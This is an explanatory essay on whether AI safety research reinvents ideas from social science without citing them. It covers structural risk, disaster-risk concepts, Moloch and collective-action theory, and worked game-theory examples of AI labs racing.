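# Does AI safety research rediscover social science without giving credit?

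## What the charge says and how it can be tested

AI safety research is the study of how to prevent serious harm from artificial intelligence. Some of it deals with faults in a single system, and some with harm that arises from competition, markets and institutions, which sociology, economics, political science and safety engineering have studied for much longer. Critics say that safety researchers often restate ideas from these fields without citing them. Defenders usually answer that the earlier work is cited, that the idea is too familiar to need a citation, or that the resemblance is superficial.

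A small example comes from probability theory. On LessWrong, a forum where many safety researchers publish, people use the phrase "conservation of expected evidence" for a rule about belief: if seeing some piece of evidence would make you more confident in a hypothesis, then not seeing it has to make you less confident. Arepo (2024), in *What wheels do EAs and rationalists reinvent?*, invited users of the Effective Altruism Forum to pair such terms with their academic equivalents. ("EAs" are effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to do the most good with its money and careers; "rationalists" are the community around LessWrong.) Karthik Tadepalli answered that this rule restates the law of iterated expectations, which in its general form reads E[E(X | Y)] = E(X). Let X be 1 if the hypothesis H is true and 0 if it is false, and let Y record whether the evidence D turned up. The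 law becomes

P(H) = P(D) · P(H | D) + P(not D) · P(H | not D).

Your confidence before looking is a weighted average of the two confidences you might have after looking, so if one is higher, the other must be lower. Tadepalli found no mention of the law in the original LessWrong post or its comments. In the same thread, Ben Millwood was sure that the LessWrong writers had known the law all along and were only "rebranding the wheel" by giving it a new name.

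### Four different complaints

Tadepalli and Millwood disagreed about how the idea had reached LessWrong, but not about the mathematics. The phrase "reinventing the wheel" is loose enough to fit several accounts of how it got there.

The most serious charge is that a writer knew a source, drew on it and did not cite it. The sociologist Robert K. Merton explained in *The Matthew Effect in Science, II* (1988) that scientists give their findings away in exchange for recognition, so they regard failure to cite a text one has drawn upon as theft. A missing citation cannot prove this charge, because it does not show that the writer knew the source. Better evidence would be an earlier text in which the same writer cites the source, or an unusual example or turn of phrase that appears in both works. The charge is refuted if the writer did cite the source and the critic overlooked it.

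Rediscovery is a milder matter, in which a later writer reaches an already published idea without having seen the earlier version. To show it, a critic needs two texts that describe the same mechanism and some reason to think the later writer didn't know the earlier one. For instance, researchers in natural language processing have complained that newcomers to the study of how language models work inside "reinvent" or "rediscover" existing methods. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, they blame the newcomers' lack of engagement with mainstream academic venues, which would explain why the newcomers didn't know the earlier work. But nobody can fully prove that a writer never came across an idea, so in many cases it will remain unclear whether the writer rediscovered it or borrowed it without credit.

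A writer can also cite a literature and hardly use it. In Arepo's thread, for example, Henry Howard listed development economics as a reinvented field, because one of the forum's highest-rated posts had argued for work on economic growth in poor countries. Erich Grunewald replied that the post mentions development economics eleven times and cites its texts. This answers the charge of reinvention, but Howard also objected that the post proposed four person-years of "careful analysis" to find things worth funding, when development economists already do such analysis. A reader can test this sort of complaint by deleting the citation and checking whether any step of the argument fails, and by looking in the cited works for findings that would have changed the conclusion. If the later text ignores such findings, it has hardly used the literature it cites.

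The broadest complaint is that a field has ignored an entire discipline. The 2023 essay "Doing EA Better" made this complaint about the study of existential risk. Specialists in system safety, the branch of engineering that looks for the causes of accidents in whole organizations, make it about AI safety. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) replies to the International AI Safety Report, an expert review of the risks of general-purpose AI. It grants that the review partly acknowledges the limits of a purely technical view, but objects that the review ignores them in its core focus. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) describes most AI safety research as either efforts to improve or constrain the model itself or unvalidated auditing and documentation rituals.

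Testing a charge this broad requires counting citations across many texts, not just in one bibliography, and showing that the neglected discipline had an answer to the question at hand. Robi Rahman denied that disaster preparedness and insurance had such an answer. After looking into both fields, Rahman reported that they had studied catastrophes only up to the regional scale, and that no one in authority had a serious plan for events that could end humanity. Arepo thought this too strong, given how much academic and government work already exists on threats such as nuclear winter and asteroids.

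### The field and its "structural" risks

People in AI safety disagree about what the field covers. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue that it should cover every project that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI, including work on biased algorithms and loss of privacy. They also show that researchers and organizations often talk and act as if the field only studied catastrophic risks from future systems. Critics who find social science missing from AI safety mostly have this narrower strand in mind, with its interest in existential risk, the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses its prospects. Where the boundary is drawn affects citation because, as Harding and Kirk-Giannini point out, it shapes what colleagues expect a researcher to have read.

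Within that strand, the writing closest to social science concerns structural risk. The standard account is *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019), a short article for the website Lawfare. At the time, analysts mostly divided AI risks into accidents, in which a system behaves in ways nobody intended, and misuse, in which a person uses AI unethically, most clearly out of malice. Both categories direct attention to the last step in the causal chain, the engineer who should have been more careful or the criminal who should not have had access. Zwetsloot and Dafoe added structural risk, which comes from the incentives and relations among many actors. They distinguish it from the other two by asking what would happen if one agent behaved differently. If the risk is structural, its level would stay roughly the same.

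Their main historical example is the European railway network before the First World War. Its interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilize quickly and completely or not at all. According to a prominent interpretation that historians still dispute, this helped cause the war and widen it. The trains ran as intended and nobody misused them. AI could affect its surroundings in a similar way, for example by making missiles and submarines easier to track. A state that feared for its nuclear deterrent might then escalate first in a crisis, even if its aims were defensive.

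Existing structures also influence AI. When an Uber self-driving car killed a person in 2018, commentators first blamed its vision system. Investigators later established that the car had detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash. Engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they worried that an oversensitive car would look bad beside competitors' cars and were under pressure to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly considering cutting the unit.

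The article is a poor example of a field that ignores social science. Zwetsloot was a doctoral student in political science, and Dafoe had done research on the motives for war. They say that they take "structure" from social scientists, and they ask for social scientists and historians to join the work on AI policy. They also put some blame on social scientists for being slow to take an interest in AI, with exceptions, especially in economics. But in their prose they credit "social scientists" as a group and name no theorist of structure.

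Four years later, the origin of the term was already hard to trace. In the LessWrong post *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, the AI researcher David Krueger (2023) made the case for structural risk. In the comments, Scott Emmons asked where the word "structural" came from, adding that the related literature Emmons knew, such as work on system safety, used "systemic". A user called mic replied with the 2019 article, which was part of the curriculum of an introductory AI safety course, and the exchange ended there. Other forum writers have been careful about sources. Footnotes in *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* mark what it takes directly from Zwetsloot and Dafoe, and another notes a near-identical concept by the safety researcher Andrew Critch, but both credits go to people who work on AI risk.

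### Forums instead of journals

*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* treats web forums, together with career advice, as one of four core sites where the safety community forms and produces knowledge. When the AI Alignment Forum opened in 2018, its founders explained that two decades earlier they might have invested in a conference or a journal, but that the internet now offered something much faster. According to the forum's *How do I get started in AI Alignment research?*, several hundred researchers contributed about two thousand posts in just under three years.

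The hurry has to do with how soon researchers expect human-level AI. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center told Transformer that someone who expects it to take off within two years may feel there is no time to write. Marius Hobbhahn, head of the safety organization Apollo Research, complained that even the fastest conferences take about three months. Krueger reported more everyday reasons in *Publish or perish*, a 2023 LessWrong post. Researchers outside universities told him that they could already talk to everyone they wanted to reach, did not know how to write machine-learning papers, and were too busy to learn.

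His readers disagreed. One, who had come over from neuroscience, called the forum's public comments far superior to waiting for peer review. Another warned that it is easy to mistake for progress work that reviewers would reject as "duplicative of work you're unaware of". Forum posts are weak on attribution because they need no reference list and no referee asks about related work before publication. Conventional publication only partly solves this problem, since another commenter remarked that the machine-learning community is itself bad at comparing new work with old. As a remedy, *An Alignment Journal* (2026) sets out plans for a peer-reviewed journal in which a reviewer would write a public abstract for each accepted paper, stating how it relates to earlier work.

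A paper on structure that cites no sociologist would look odd in a sociology journal but is close to normal on a forum. A missing reference on a forum is therefore weak evidence of what the writer had read.

### How credit disappears without theft

Scientists often make the same discovery independently. In 1961 Merton argued that all discoveries are in principle multiples of this kind, so only those made once need explaining. On this view, independent rediscovery is ordinary and no sign of bad faith. *Classics in Historiography of Science* recounts that he acknowledged others had used the argument from multiple discoveries before him. Merton counted two findings as a multiple if the discoverers or their informed peers regarded them as equivalent, even if they were not identical. That standard works well among physicists, but less well between a sociologist and someone who writes about neural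 networks, because few people are informed peers of both.

Merton also described "obliteration by incorporation", in which an idea becomes so widely known that people use it without naming its source, and many eventually no longer know it had one. Calhoun (2010), in *Robert K. Merton*, notes that this happened to Merton's own work. The law of iterated expectations seems to be another clear example, because a statistician who uses it would rarely think of citing anyone.

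Merton was fairly relaxed about such omissions because he thought knowledgeable peers would recognize the unstated reference anyway. That depends on the reader. A political scientist who sees the word "structure" in an essay on AI can supply the missing names, while a programmer may well think the idea is the essayist's own. Obliteration can also happen indirectly, when a work absorbs its predecessors and readers then cite only that work, much as mic did in answer to Emmons. Even when nobody has lost credit they wanted, readers lose a source where they could check the claim and find other material. They may never learn that the idea has a history that includes objections and failed applications.

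### Five questions for each case

Vague accusations become easier to judge when the same questions go to every case:

1. Is the earlier idea the same mechanism, or only a similar word?
2. Did the later text credit it?
3. Who complained, and what was the reply?
4. Did the omission cause an error?
5. What does the later text add?

Comparing ideas by their names can mislead. Fearnley and Habli argue in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* that "safety" in AI has drifted from its meaning in safety science and now covers both milder harms and new kinds of harm, so the shared word may hide two different ideas. Arepo's thread paired LessWrong's notion that categories are clusters of similar things with the sorites paradox, the old puzzle about how many grains make a heap. Chris Leong objected that the two were very different and that Wittgenstein's "family resemblances" came closer. A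 better test is to describe both ideas without their names, stating who acts, what each party wants and how their actions lead to the result, and then compare the descriptions.

Checking whether a work gives credit means reading its whole reference list and, for a forum post, the links, footnotes and comments as well. Even a work that cites its source may give it too little credit. Merton admitted in 1973 that his first paper on unequal credit in science had drawn so heavily on Harriet Zuckerman's interviews with Nobel laureates that she should have been named as co-author.

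The exact wording of the complaint matters because people tend to exaggerate it when they repeat it. Emmons asked where a word came from and did not accuse anyone.

Omissions do real damage when they lead to errors, but such errors are harder to establish than gaps in a bibliography. In the probability example, the rule was correct. The only mistake Tadepalli found was that the LessWrong post presented it as a consequence of Bayesianism, when it follows from the axioms of probability alone. Krueger makes the much more serious claim, in a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, that ignoring structural causes led the safety community to make predictable mistakes, such as being too optimistic that companies would put safety ahead of competitiveness. Supporting that claim would require showing that safety researchers held this optimistic view and that reading the older literature would have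 changed their minds.

Work that repeats an older idea may still contribute something. Arepo, who started the search for reinvented ideas, conceded that the criticism fails if a new concept usefully unites separate fields. Another user, Linch, argued that a fresh presentation of a known problem might be a better way to teach it. Old mechanisms can also give new results when a premise changes. "Gradual Disempowerment", a 2025 paper, changes a large one by supposing that AI can replace people in the economy, culture and the state.

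## Disaster research and the study of existential risk

Critics have made the charge most fully against the study of existential risk as a whole, in which AI is the largest topic. For *The State of Global Catastrophic Risk Research*, Jehn, Engler and colleagues searched a bibliographic database and found 3,437 documents that mention "existential risk" or "global catastrophic risk". They grouped the relevant ones by shared references, and the AI group had the most papers, with climate change a close second. They also describe a change of method. Early researchers assessed each great danger separately, an approach that the philosopher Toby Ord set out most clearly in *The Precipice* (2020). Later researchers objected that this was too simple and that other fields had a better way to analyse risk.

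### Two complaints from inside the field

Kemp, a co-author of that review, had made the objection some years earlier in *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2021). He and Cremer wrote as insiders, from the two main British institutes for the study of existential risk. They criticize what they call the "techno-utopian approach", which they trace to the philosopher Nick Bostrom and also find in Ord. Its followers judge a catastrophe mainly by how much of a vast, technologically advanced future it would destroy. Cremer and Kemp argue that these followers treat risk only as hazard and ignore disaster risk reduction, the field that studies how to limit the harm from events such as floods and earthquakes.

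Cremer and Kemp do name exceptions, but use citation counts to show how little influence these had. In May 2021, Google Scholar listed 1,046 citations for two of Bostrom's papers combined and 24 for *Governing Boring Apocalypses* (Liu, Lauta and Maas, 2018), which applies the concepts of disaster research to existential risk. Cremer and Kemp acknowledge that the comparison is imperfect. Bostrom's papers, from 2002 and 2013, had far longer to collect citations.

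In January 2023, about ten anonymous effective altruists, most of whom worked on existential risk, took up the argument in a long essay, *Doing EA Better*. They posted it soon after the collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder had been a major donor to the movement. One section, "We need to stop reinventing the wheel", names three disciplines that the movement had "almost entirely ignored": disaster risk reduction, futures studies (the systematic exploration of possible futures), and science and technology studies (which examines how societies and technologies shape each other). As a result, the essay argues, the movement had started near the beginning of each discipline's history and was relearning its lessons the hard way. Disaster researchers had given up the hazard-by-hazard method decades earlier. The essay also mentions a young effective altruist trained in disaster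 risk reduction who was repeatedly told to leave it for AI alignment.

According to the essay, the movement never engaged with these literatures, so most of its examples are of neglect, despite the title of the section. Neither text accuses anyone of hiding a source they used. The nearest thing to a rediscovery is in a footnote about "deep uncertainty", a term planners use when people do not know, or cannot agree on, how actions lead to consequences, how likely these are, or which of them matter. The footnote calls the effective altruists' concept of "cluelessness" remarkably similar, but does not say whether the people who adopted it knew the older one.

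The charge goes too far in the case of science and technology studies. Both texts criticize existential risk researchers for tending to assume that technology advances regardless of what people decide, a view that most scholars in the discipline reject. For that rejection, Cremer and Kemp cite a 2015 article by Dafoe in one of the discipline's journals. Dafoe later co-wrote the standard account of structural risk, so at least one leading writer on AI risk had engaged with the discipline years before either text appeared.

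### Hazard, exposure and vulnerability

A hazard is something that could cause harm, such as an earthquake. Exposure is who and what is in its way, and vulnerability is how badly they suffer when it strikes. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022), a guide to risk concepts for AI researchers, uses the example of a chemical plant. Its owners can reduce the hazard by using less dangerous chemicals, exposure by building the plant far from towns, and vulnerability by giving the workers protective clothing. Cremer and Kemp add a fourth element, the risk that a response itself causes harm. They take this four-part scheme from climate science, mainly from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC).

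By contrast, a researcher who goes hazard by hazard lists the dangers, estimates how likely each is to cause a catastrophe within, say, a century, and works on them separately. The two methods can lead to different advice. Suppose a million people depend on one electricity grid, and three things could cause a long outage. Serious harm comes to 1% of those who lose power, because hospitals and water pumps stop.

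| Hazard | Chance per year | People who lose power | Share seriously harmed | Expected victims per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Storm | 5% | 400,000 | 1% | 200 |
| Cyberattack | 2% | 1,000,000 | 1% | 200 |
| Failure of the AI system that runs the grid | 3% | 1,000,000 | 1% | 300 |

The total is 700 expected victims a year. Removing the largest hazard, the AI system, would reduce that to 400. Backup batteries and water tanks would reduce it to 350 if they halved the share of people harmed, and they would also help in an outage nobody had foreseen.

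In general, if *p* is the chance of each hazard, *E* the number of people exposed to it and *V* the vulnerability they share, then

Risk = V × (p₁E₁ + p₂E₂ + p₃E₃).

Halving vulnerability (*V*) halves the expected number of victims, so it helps more than removing any one hazard unless that hazard accounts for at least half of the total. If the AI system had a 12% chance of failing each year, the total would be 1,600. Removing the system would leave 400 expected victims, and halving vulnerability would leave 800.

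Many AI safety researchers believe the real world looks more like this second case. *Doing EA Better* complains about estimates that attribute almost twice as much existential risk to unaligned AI as to everything else combined. Anyone who accepts such an estimate has a reason to concentrate on AI, even if they use the vocabulary of disaster research. Cremer and Kemp do not accept Ord's estimate, which they say relies on a survey of machine-learning researchers that has questionable value for this purpose. The apparent dispute about method is therefore partly a dispute about how dangerous AI is.

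The sum also assumes that the same batteries help whatever caused the outage, which is reasonable for a storm. But *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* defines a "threat" as a hazard with the intent to exploit a vulnerability, and a capable AI system with harmful goals could look for whatever weakness remained. The sum leaves out costs too, and halving vulnerability might be far more expensive than replacing one control system.

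It also wrongly treats the hazards as independent. Cremer and Kemp's example is cooling the planet by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. On its own, the spraying does not seem to threaten a global catastrophe. But if a war or a solar flare stopped it for a long time, the suppressed warming would return rapidly and could be catastrophic. A researcher who assessed the spraying and the war separately would miss this risk.

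The distinction between hazard and exposure is also harder to apply to AI. Nobody can prevent an earthquake, so people who want to save lives have to focus on buildings, but people can decide not to build an AI system. Cremer and Kemp want researchers to take bans and moratoriums seriously, and they cite the 1976 convention against hostile weather modification, which seems to have curtailed research. They suggest that believing technology can't be stopped leads scholars to neglect exposure. But a ban on a dangerous technology removes the hazard, so one of the policies they most want considered fits the hazard-by-hazard method quite well.

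### What defenders replied

John Halstead, commenting on *Doing EA Better*, argued that it deferred to experts selectively. He had an interest in the matter, since Cremer and Kemp criticized a document he wrote on climate change for asking only whether climate change would kill everyone. In his view, *Doing EA Better* told effective altruists to listen to specialists, yet set aside the climate economists in favour of a few scientists with more alarming views. The essay's authors replied that economic models are least reliable in the extreme cases that matter for existential risk. Both positions are defensible. Reading more widely doesn't settle such disputes, because disciplines disagree and somebody still has to decide which has the better model. Another commenter already agreed that effective altruists should reinvent less, but found nothing in the essay that strengthened the case and wanted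 fewer proposals with fuller arguments.

Some people who worry about AI object to this whole line of criticism. They think critics should instead show that AI is very unlikely to kill everyone or that nobody can do anything about the danger. They are partly right, because a narrow reading list does not make an argument false. But they assume that the way to set priorities is to estimate the probability of each danger, which the critics dispute.

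Critics could get past this impasse by naming a particular vulnerability that deserves more work than AI does. The essay's section on vulnerability makes general recommendations (redundancy, diversity and modularity), and its example of a cascading failure is FTX. After FTX crashed, the authors added in the comments that a simple mapping exercise would "easily have revealed" how exposed and vulnerable the movement was to such a crash, but by then this was much easier to see.

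Robi Rahman's more substantial reply was that the older fields had studied nothing larger than regional disasters. Their findings about recovery may not apply to a global disaster, because a flooded town gets help from outside and a ruined planet would not. Insurers also have no reason to plan for extinction, since nobody would be left to make a claim. Still, the three concepts do not depend on the number of deaths. Arepo also pointed out that smaller disasters matter to people who care about the distant future if civilization might never fully recover from them.

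Disaster research has since moved to the larger scale, with outside help. *What could go wrong?*, a newsletter article, describes a 2023 report for the United Nations Office for Disaster Risk Reduction in which Stauffer and colleagues looked for hazards that could combine with vulnerabilities and exposures to set off a global or existential catastrophe. Maxime Stauffer belongs to the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance, which *Doing EA Better* mentions as a promoter of effective altruists' policy ideas. Sundaram and Mani thank both Stauffer and a member of the UN office in *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a review from the Cambridge institute where Kemp had worked. The report weakens the claim that disaster research has nothing to offer at this scale, but it does not show that disaster researchers began working at this scale on their own.

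Another reply points to Bostrom's "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" (2019). Bostrom hypothesizes that if technology continues to develop, it will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from doing destructive things, and global governance is weak. For example, someone might invent a weapon of mass destruction that almost anyone could make. Bostrom's threshold for devastation is lower than extinction. According to *civilizational vulnerabilities*, a forum summary, it is the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade.

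This is a weakness of society as a whole, and it matters for many technologies at once, so Bostrom did look beyond single hazards. But he uses "vulnerability" differently from disaster researchers, for whom it determines how much people suffer once a hazard strikes. Bostrom is mostly concerned with the conditions that allow someone to set the hazard off, and the proposed remedies, preventive policing and stronger global governance, are meant to prevent this. Cremer and Kemp discuss the paper mainly as an example of a dangerous response. They fear that a worldwide surveillance system, in which citizens would wear tags with cameras and microphones, could entrench an authoritarian state.

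### The older concepts in research on AI

Liu and colleagues published *Governing Boring Apocalypses* almost five years before *Doing EA Better* appeared, and the University of Copenhagen lists their paper under its Center for Disaster Research. They observed that researchers usually describe existential risks, including misaligned AI, as single events that lead directly to extinction. They wanted equal attention given to the weaknesses that could turn a lesser event into a fatal one. They also warned that work on direct hazards may indirectly make humanity more susceptible. In the grid example, the region might scrap its backup batteries because the AI controller is so reliable.

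The concepts had reached AI safety by June 2022, when *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* presented the equation "Risk = Hazard × Exposure × Vulnerability". In the paper, the multiplication sign means only that the factors interact. A longer version divides the product by the ability to cope. The paper concludes that the risk of an existential catastrophe is infinite, because humanity could not recover from one. Halving an infinite risk leaves it infinite, so the equation supports the importance of existential risk but cannot be used to choose between remedies.

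*Towards Concrete and Connected AI Risk Assessment* (2023), which came out in the same month as *Doing EA Better*, also sorted AI risk factors into hazard, exposure and vulnerability, and credited the scheme to a traditional risk management framework. However, it defined vulnerability as the features of an AI system that make it susceptible to harm, whereas in disaster research the term would cover the people who depend on the system.

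More recent work on AI risk borrows a lot from older fields, though mostly from engineering and security. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) recommends established lists of hazards, such as a cybersecurity catalogue of hackers' techniques. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) adopts a standard definition of "hazard", then maps the path from cause to harm for one risk at a time. *CENTRY* (2026) follows the US standards agency NIST in calculating risk from the likelihood and severity of harm. Exposure and vulnerability affect both, but a single figure for expected harm does not show whether to reduce exposure or vulnerability.

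AI companies also tend to track dangers by category. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one company's rule for choosing the categories, which requires, among other things, that the harm be felt immediately or be impossible to remedy. That rule leaves out slow, repairable damage, even if the damage would leave people less able to survive the next shock.

Some authors do consider exposure and vulnerability. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes an AI system by its capability, autonomy, access to the outside world, persistence and strategic competence, and treats weak safeguards as a separate condition. Disaster researchers would call access a kind of exposure and weak safeguards a vulnerability, although most of the variables still describe the AI system itself. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is closer to disaster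 research. It reports a survey in which 272 experts rated how vulnerable seven kinds of actor and fourteen sectors of society were to each of 24 AI risks. The experts also rated how much responsibility each actor bore, so readers can compare who is vulnerable to a risk with who is responsible for dealing with it.

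## "Moloch" and the theory of collective action

Writers on AI safety have paid far more attention to competition than to vulnerability, and some call competition's worst effects "Moloch". The name comes from Scott Alexander's *Meditations on Moloch* (2014), a blog essay built around Allen Ginsberg's poem *Howl*. In the poem, Moloch, the biblical god of child sacrifice, stands for modern civilization. Alexander argues that societies keep doing things that everyone in them hates because competitors who sacrifice something valuable for an advantage beat those who don't, until everyone has made the sacrifice and nobody is ahead.

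His clearest example is a lake with a thousand fish farms. Each farm earns $1,000 a month, minus $1 for every farm that pollutes the water, so if they all pollute, nobody earns anything. A filter costs $300 a month, so if everyone installs one, each farm earns $700. But a filter saves its owner only $1, because the other $999 of benefit goes to the neighbours. A farmer who unplugs the filter while the rest keep theirs makes $999 and cuts everyone else to $699. The others soon do the same, and the lake is polluted again.

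### Four older accounts

Economists and political scientists call this a collective action problem, in which each party does what is best for itself and all end up worse off. In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson attacked the assumption that people with a common interest will act on it. Members of a large group benefit from a successful lobby whether or not they paid for it, and one person's contribution hardly changes the outcome, so most keep their money. Olson expected large groups to fail unless they could force members to pay or offer them something outsiders couldn't have, such as cheap insurance.

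The herders in "The Tragedy of the Commons", which the biologist Garrett Hardin published in 1968, face much the same problem as the fish farmers. A herder who puts another cow on a shared pasture keeps the whole profit and bears only a fraction of the damage from overgrazing. Hardin's remedy was "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon".

Robert Jervis's "Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma" (1978) describes states that may want only to be safe. When one state arms to defend itself, its neighbour can't be sure why and arms in response. Jervis thought the danger was greatest when attack is easier than defence and the weapons for both look alike.

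In *Governing the Commons* (1990), Elinor Ostrom objected to treating such stories as predictions. For centuries, for example, farmers in the Swiss village of Törbel followed a rule that nobody could send more cows to the summer pasture than they could feed through the winter. Ostrom compared communities that had managed a shared resource successfully with others that had failed. The successful ones tended to have clear boundaries, monitors who answered to the users, and penalties that started small.

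### What the essay credits and what it adds

Alexander names none of these four, though he names many other people, including Nick Bostrom, the economist Robin Hanson and the geographer Jared Diamond. He uses established terms such as "prisoner's dilemma" and "race to the bottom" without saying where they come from, but they are so common that Merton's obliteration by incorporation probably explains the omission. He also doesn't claim to have discovered the problem. He admits that capitalists behaving badly is hardly an original subject, and says that Marx, about whom he knows very little, seems to have understood the mechanism very well.

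Complaints about Alexander's sources mostly concern other writers. One reader wrote that the passage on agriculture practically quotes Yuval Noah Harari's *Sapiens*, but the passage credits Diamond with calling agriculture humanity's worst mistake, and the standard English edition of *Sapiens* came out weeks after the essay. The podcast Very Bad Wizards asks in its notes to one episode whether Alexander's view of human nature ignores the work of Joe Henrich, who studies how cultures evolve, and the economist Robert Frank.

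Frank is a good candidate. Soon after the essay appeared, a LessWrong reader was surprised to find no name for its central problem in the academic literature, since the tragedy of the commons and similar ideas seemed close but not identical. Another reader supplied Frank's term "positional arms race", for a contest in which rivals spend money to get ahead of one another and the spending cancels out. The term fits Alexander's example of parents who both take jobs to outbid other families for a house near a good school, but not his example of the lake, where dirty water would cost a farmer money even if no farmer cared about being richer than the rest.

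Writers have since used the name without the theory. In 2025, the Language Log post *Moloch's bargain* discussed an AI paper of the same title. The blogger could not see what the god had to do with AI until the paper's bibliography led to Alexander and then to Ginsberg. Readers who trace the name this way will find Ginsberg but may never hear of Olson.

Alexander does add that technology can weaken each of the restraints that keep competition from destroying everything people value. He lists four: spare resources, physical limits, the need to please customers and voters, and coordination. For instance, employers have to offer tolerable conditions only as long as they need workers. He concludes that the one lasting solution is a "Gardener", a superintelligent AI that shares human values and rules over everything.

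The farmers of Törbel are an obvious objection, because they managed without anyone so powerful. Alexander could reasonably answer that Ostrom deliberately studied small cases, each with at most about 15,000 people and within one country, whereas AI companies compete across borders and keep secrets. But his essay lists guilds, friendships and religions as things that coordinate people without explaining much about why some of them succeed. Ostrom's book is largely about that question, so the missing literature does seem to have weakened the argument here.

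### Two laboratories, two games

Using one name for all these situations also hides a difference that affects what anyone should do about them. Suppose two laboratories, A and B, are building similar AI systems for a market worth $12 billion. Each can be careful or rush. If both make the same choice, they split the market equally. If only one rushes, it gets $10 billion and the other gets $2 billion. Each laboratory that rushes also adds an independent 20% chance of a disaster that wipes out both laboratories' profits. The table gives their expected profits in billions, with A's first.

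| | B is careful | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| A is careful | 6, 6 | 1.6, 8 |
| A rushes | 8, 1.6 | 3.8, 3.8 |

If B is careful, A earns 8 by rushing and 6 by being careful. If B rushes, A earns 3.8 by rushing and 1.6 by being careful. So A rushes whatever it expects B to do, and B does the same. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because each earns 3.8 when both could have earned 6 by being careful.

Now let each laboratory that rushes add a 50% chance of disaster, and leave everything else as it was.

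| | B is careful | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| A is careful | 6, 6 | 1, 5 |
| A rushes | 5, 1 | 1.5, 1.5 |

A still does better to rush if B rushes, but if B is careful, A now prefers to be careful too. Game theorists call this an assurance game, or a stag hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if none of them runs off after a hare. It has two stable outcomes, and which one the laboratories reach depends on what they expect each other to do.

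Promises do nothing in the prisoner's dilemma if the laboratories meet only once, because A would earn $2 billion more by rushing even if it were certain that B would be careful. Someone has to change the payoffs, and a $3 billion fine for rushing would be enough, because A would then do better to be careful whatever B did. The assurance game needs no fine. If *c* is the chance A gives to B being careful, A expects 6*c* + (1 − *c*) from being careful and 5*c* + 1.5(1 − *c*) from rushing. Being careful has the higher expected payoff when *c* is above one third, so inspections or published test results might be all the reassurance the laboratories need.

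Mistaking one game for the other can therefore do harm. A government that relies on voluntary pledges in a prisoner's dilemma should expect companies to break them. In an assurance game, a government that keeps saying nobody can stop the race may lower each laboratory's trust in the other until both rush.

Alexander's essay contains both games. The lake is a prisoner's dilemma with a thousand players. But he also imagines a country where everyone gives themselves electric shocks for eight hours a day, because the citizens kill anyone who refuses. They would all stop if they were sure the others would too. His scientists are in the same position, since none wants to adopt better statistical methods alone, but each would if everyone else did.

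In *Slaying Alexander's Moloch*, published on Nintil, the blogger Artir goes through the examples one by one and complains that they mix different problems. Artir's remedies differ as the two tables would suggest. In the country of electric shocks, someone admits over dinner that the system is nonsense, the family agrees, and the idea spreads from one trusted circle to the next. The fish farmers get a contract that takes effect only if every farm signs it, with a court to fine anyone who cheats. A farm can then no longer earn $999 by staying out while the others clean up. It can sign and earn $700 or refuse and earn nothing. Artir concedes that a stubborn farmer might demand payment for signing, and that the court would have to decide whether there was ever a right to pollute.

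Artir also argues that true prisoner's dilemmas are rare, since people usually deal with each other repeatedly and can punish a cheat next time. This is a good point about fish farmers, but it is weaker for AI companies if one round of cheating might cause a disaster that leaves no later chance to punish it.

The Nintil reply's 36-item bibliography credits Martin Shubik with the "dollar auction", a bidding game that Alexander describes without naming its source. But it omits Ostrom, who had worked through a very similar contract for Hardin's herders, with unanimous agreement and an outside enforcer. So a critic of the essay offered one of her central ideas without crediting her, and may well not have known it was hers.

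### A test by crowdsourcing

In an October 2024 forum thread, Arepo tried to find out how common such cases are. Each answer named one community concept, and replies had to cite at least one academic work, or a good Wikipedia article, on a related idea. Arepo planned to collect the results in a public spreadsheet and asked readers not to downvote answers, since a failed match would also be informative.

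The best-argued match was Tadepalli's, between "conservation of expected evidence" and the law of iterated expectations. Another contributor traced two decision theories popular on LessWrong to the philosophical idea of "resolute choice" and to work by Wolfgang Spohn, but cautioned that nobody seems to agree on how the LessWrong versions are defined. Other entries were unconvincing. One user assumed that psychologists had come up with the "moral circle" first, then learned that it came from the philosopher Peter Singer, who is himself an effective altruist. Someone objected to pairing longtermism, the view that the distant future matters greatly, with "progress studies", because longtermism is older and its goals conflict with those of progress studies.

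The first suggested equivalent for Moloch was the tragedy of the commons. Mo Putera preferred a coordination failure caused by a positional arms race, and admitted once making the same mistake. Someone else asked whether Moloch was just a fanciful word for coordination traps. Linch replied that the core idea, that Nash equilibria may not be Pareto efficient, is close to trivial. (In a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by changing course alone. An outcome is Pareto efficient if nobody can do better without somebody else doing worse.) Tadepalli agreed with Linch, but took the core idea to be that a game can have several equilibria, some better for everyone than others.

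Linch's claim applies to both of the laboratories' games, but Tadepalli's applies only to the assurance game, because a prisoner's dilemma played once has a single equilibrium. Two people who know game theory thought they agreed about Moloch but described different things, which suggests that the name does blur the distinction.

Linch hoped the new presentation would teach better, and also found the community's terms easier to remember than the academic ones. The evidence on teaching is mixed. Artir had heard of readers who saw perverse incentives everywhere after reading the essay. But one LessWrong reader lost track of its point by the end and posted notes on it, and another thanked the note-taker because the original had made no sense to them.

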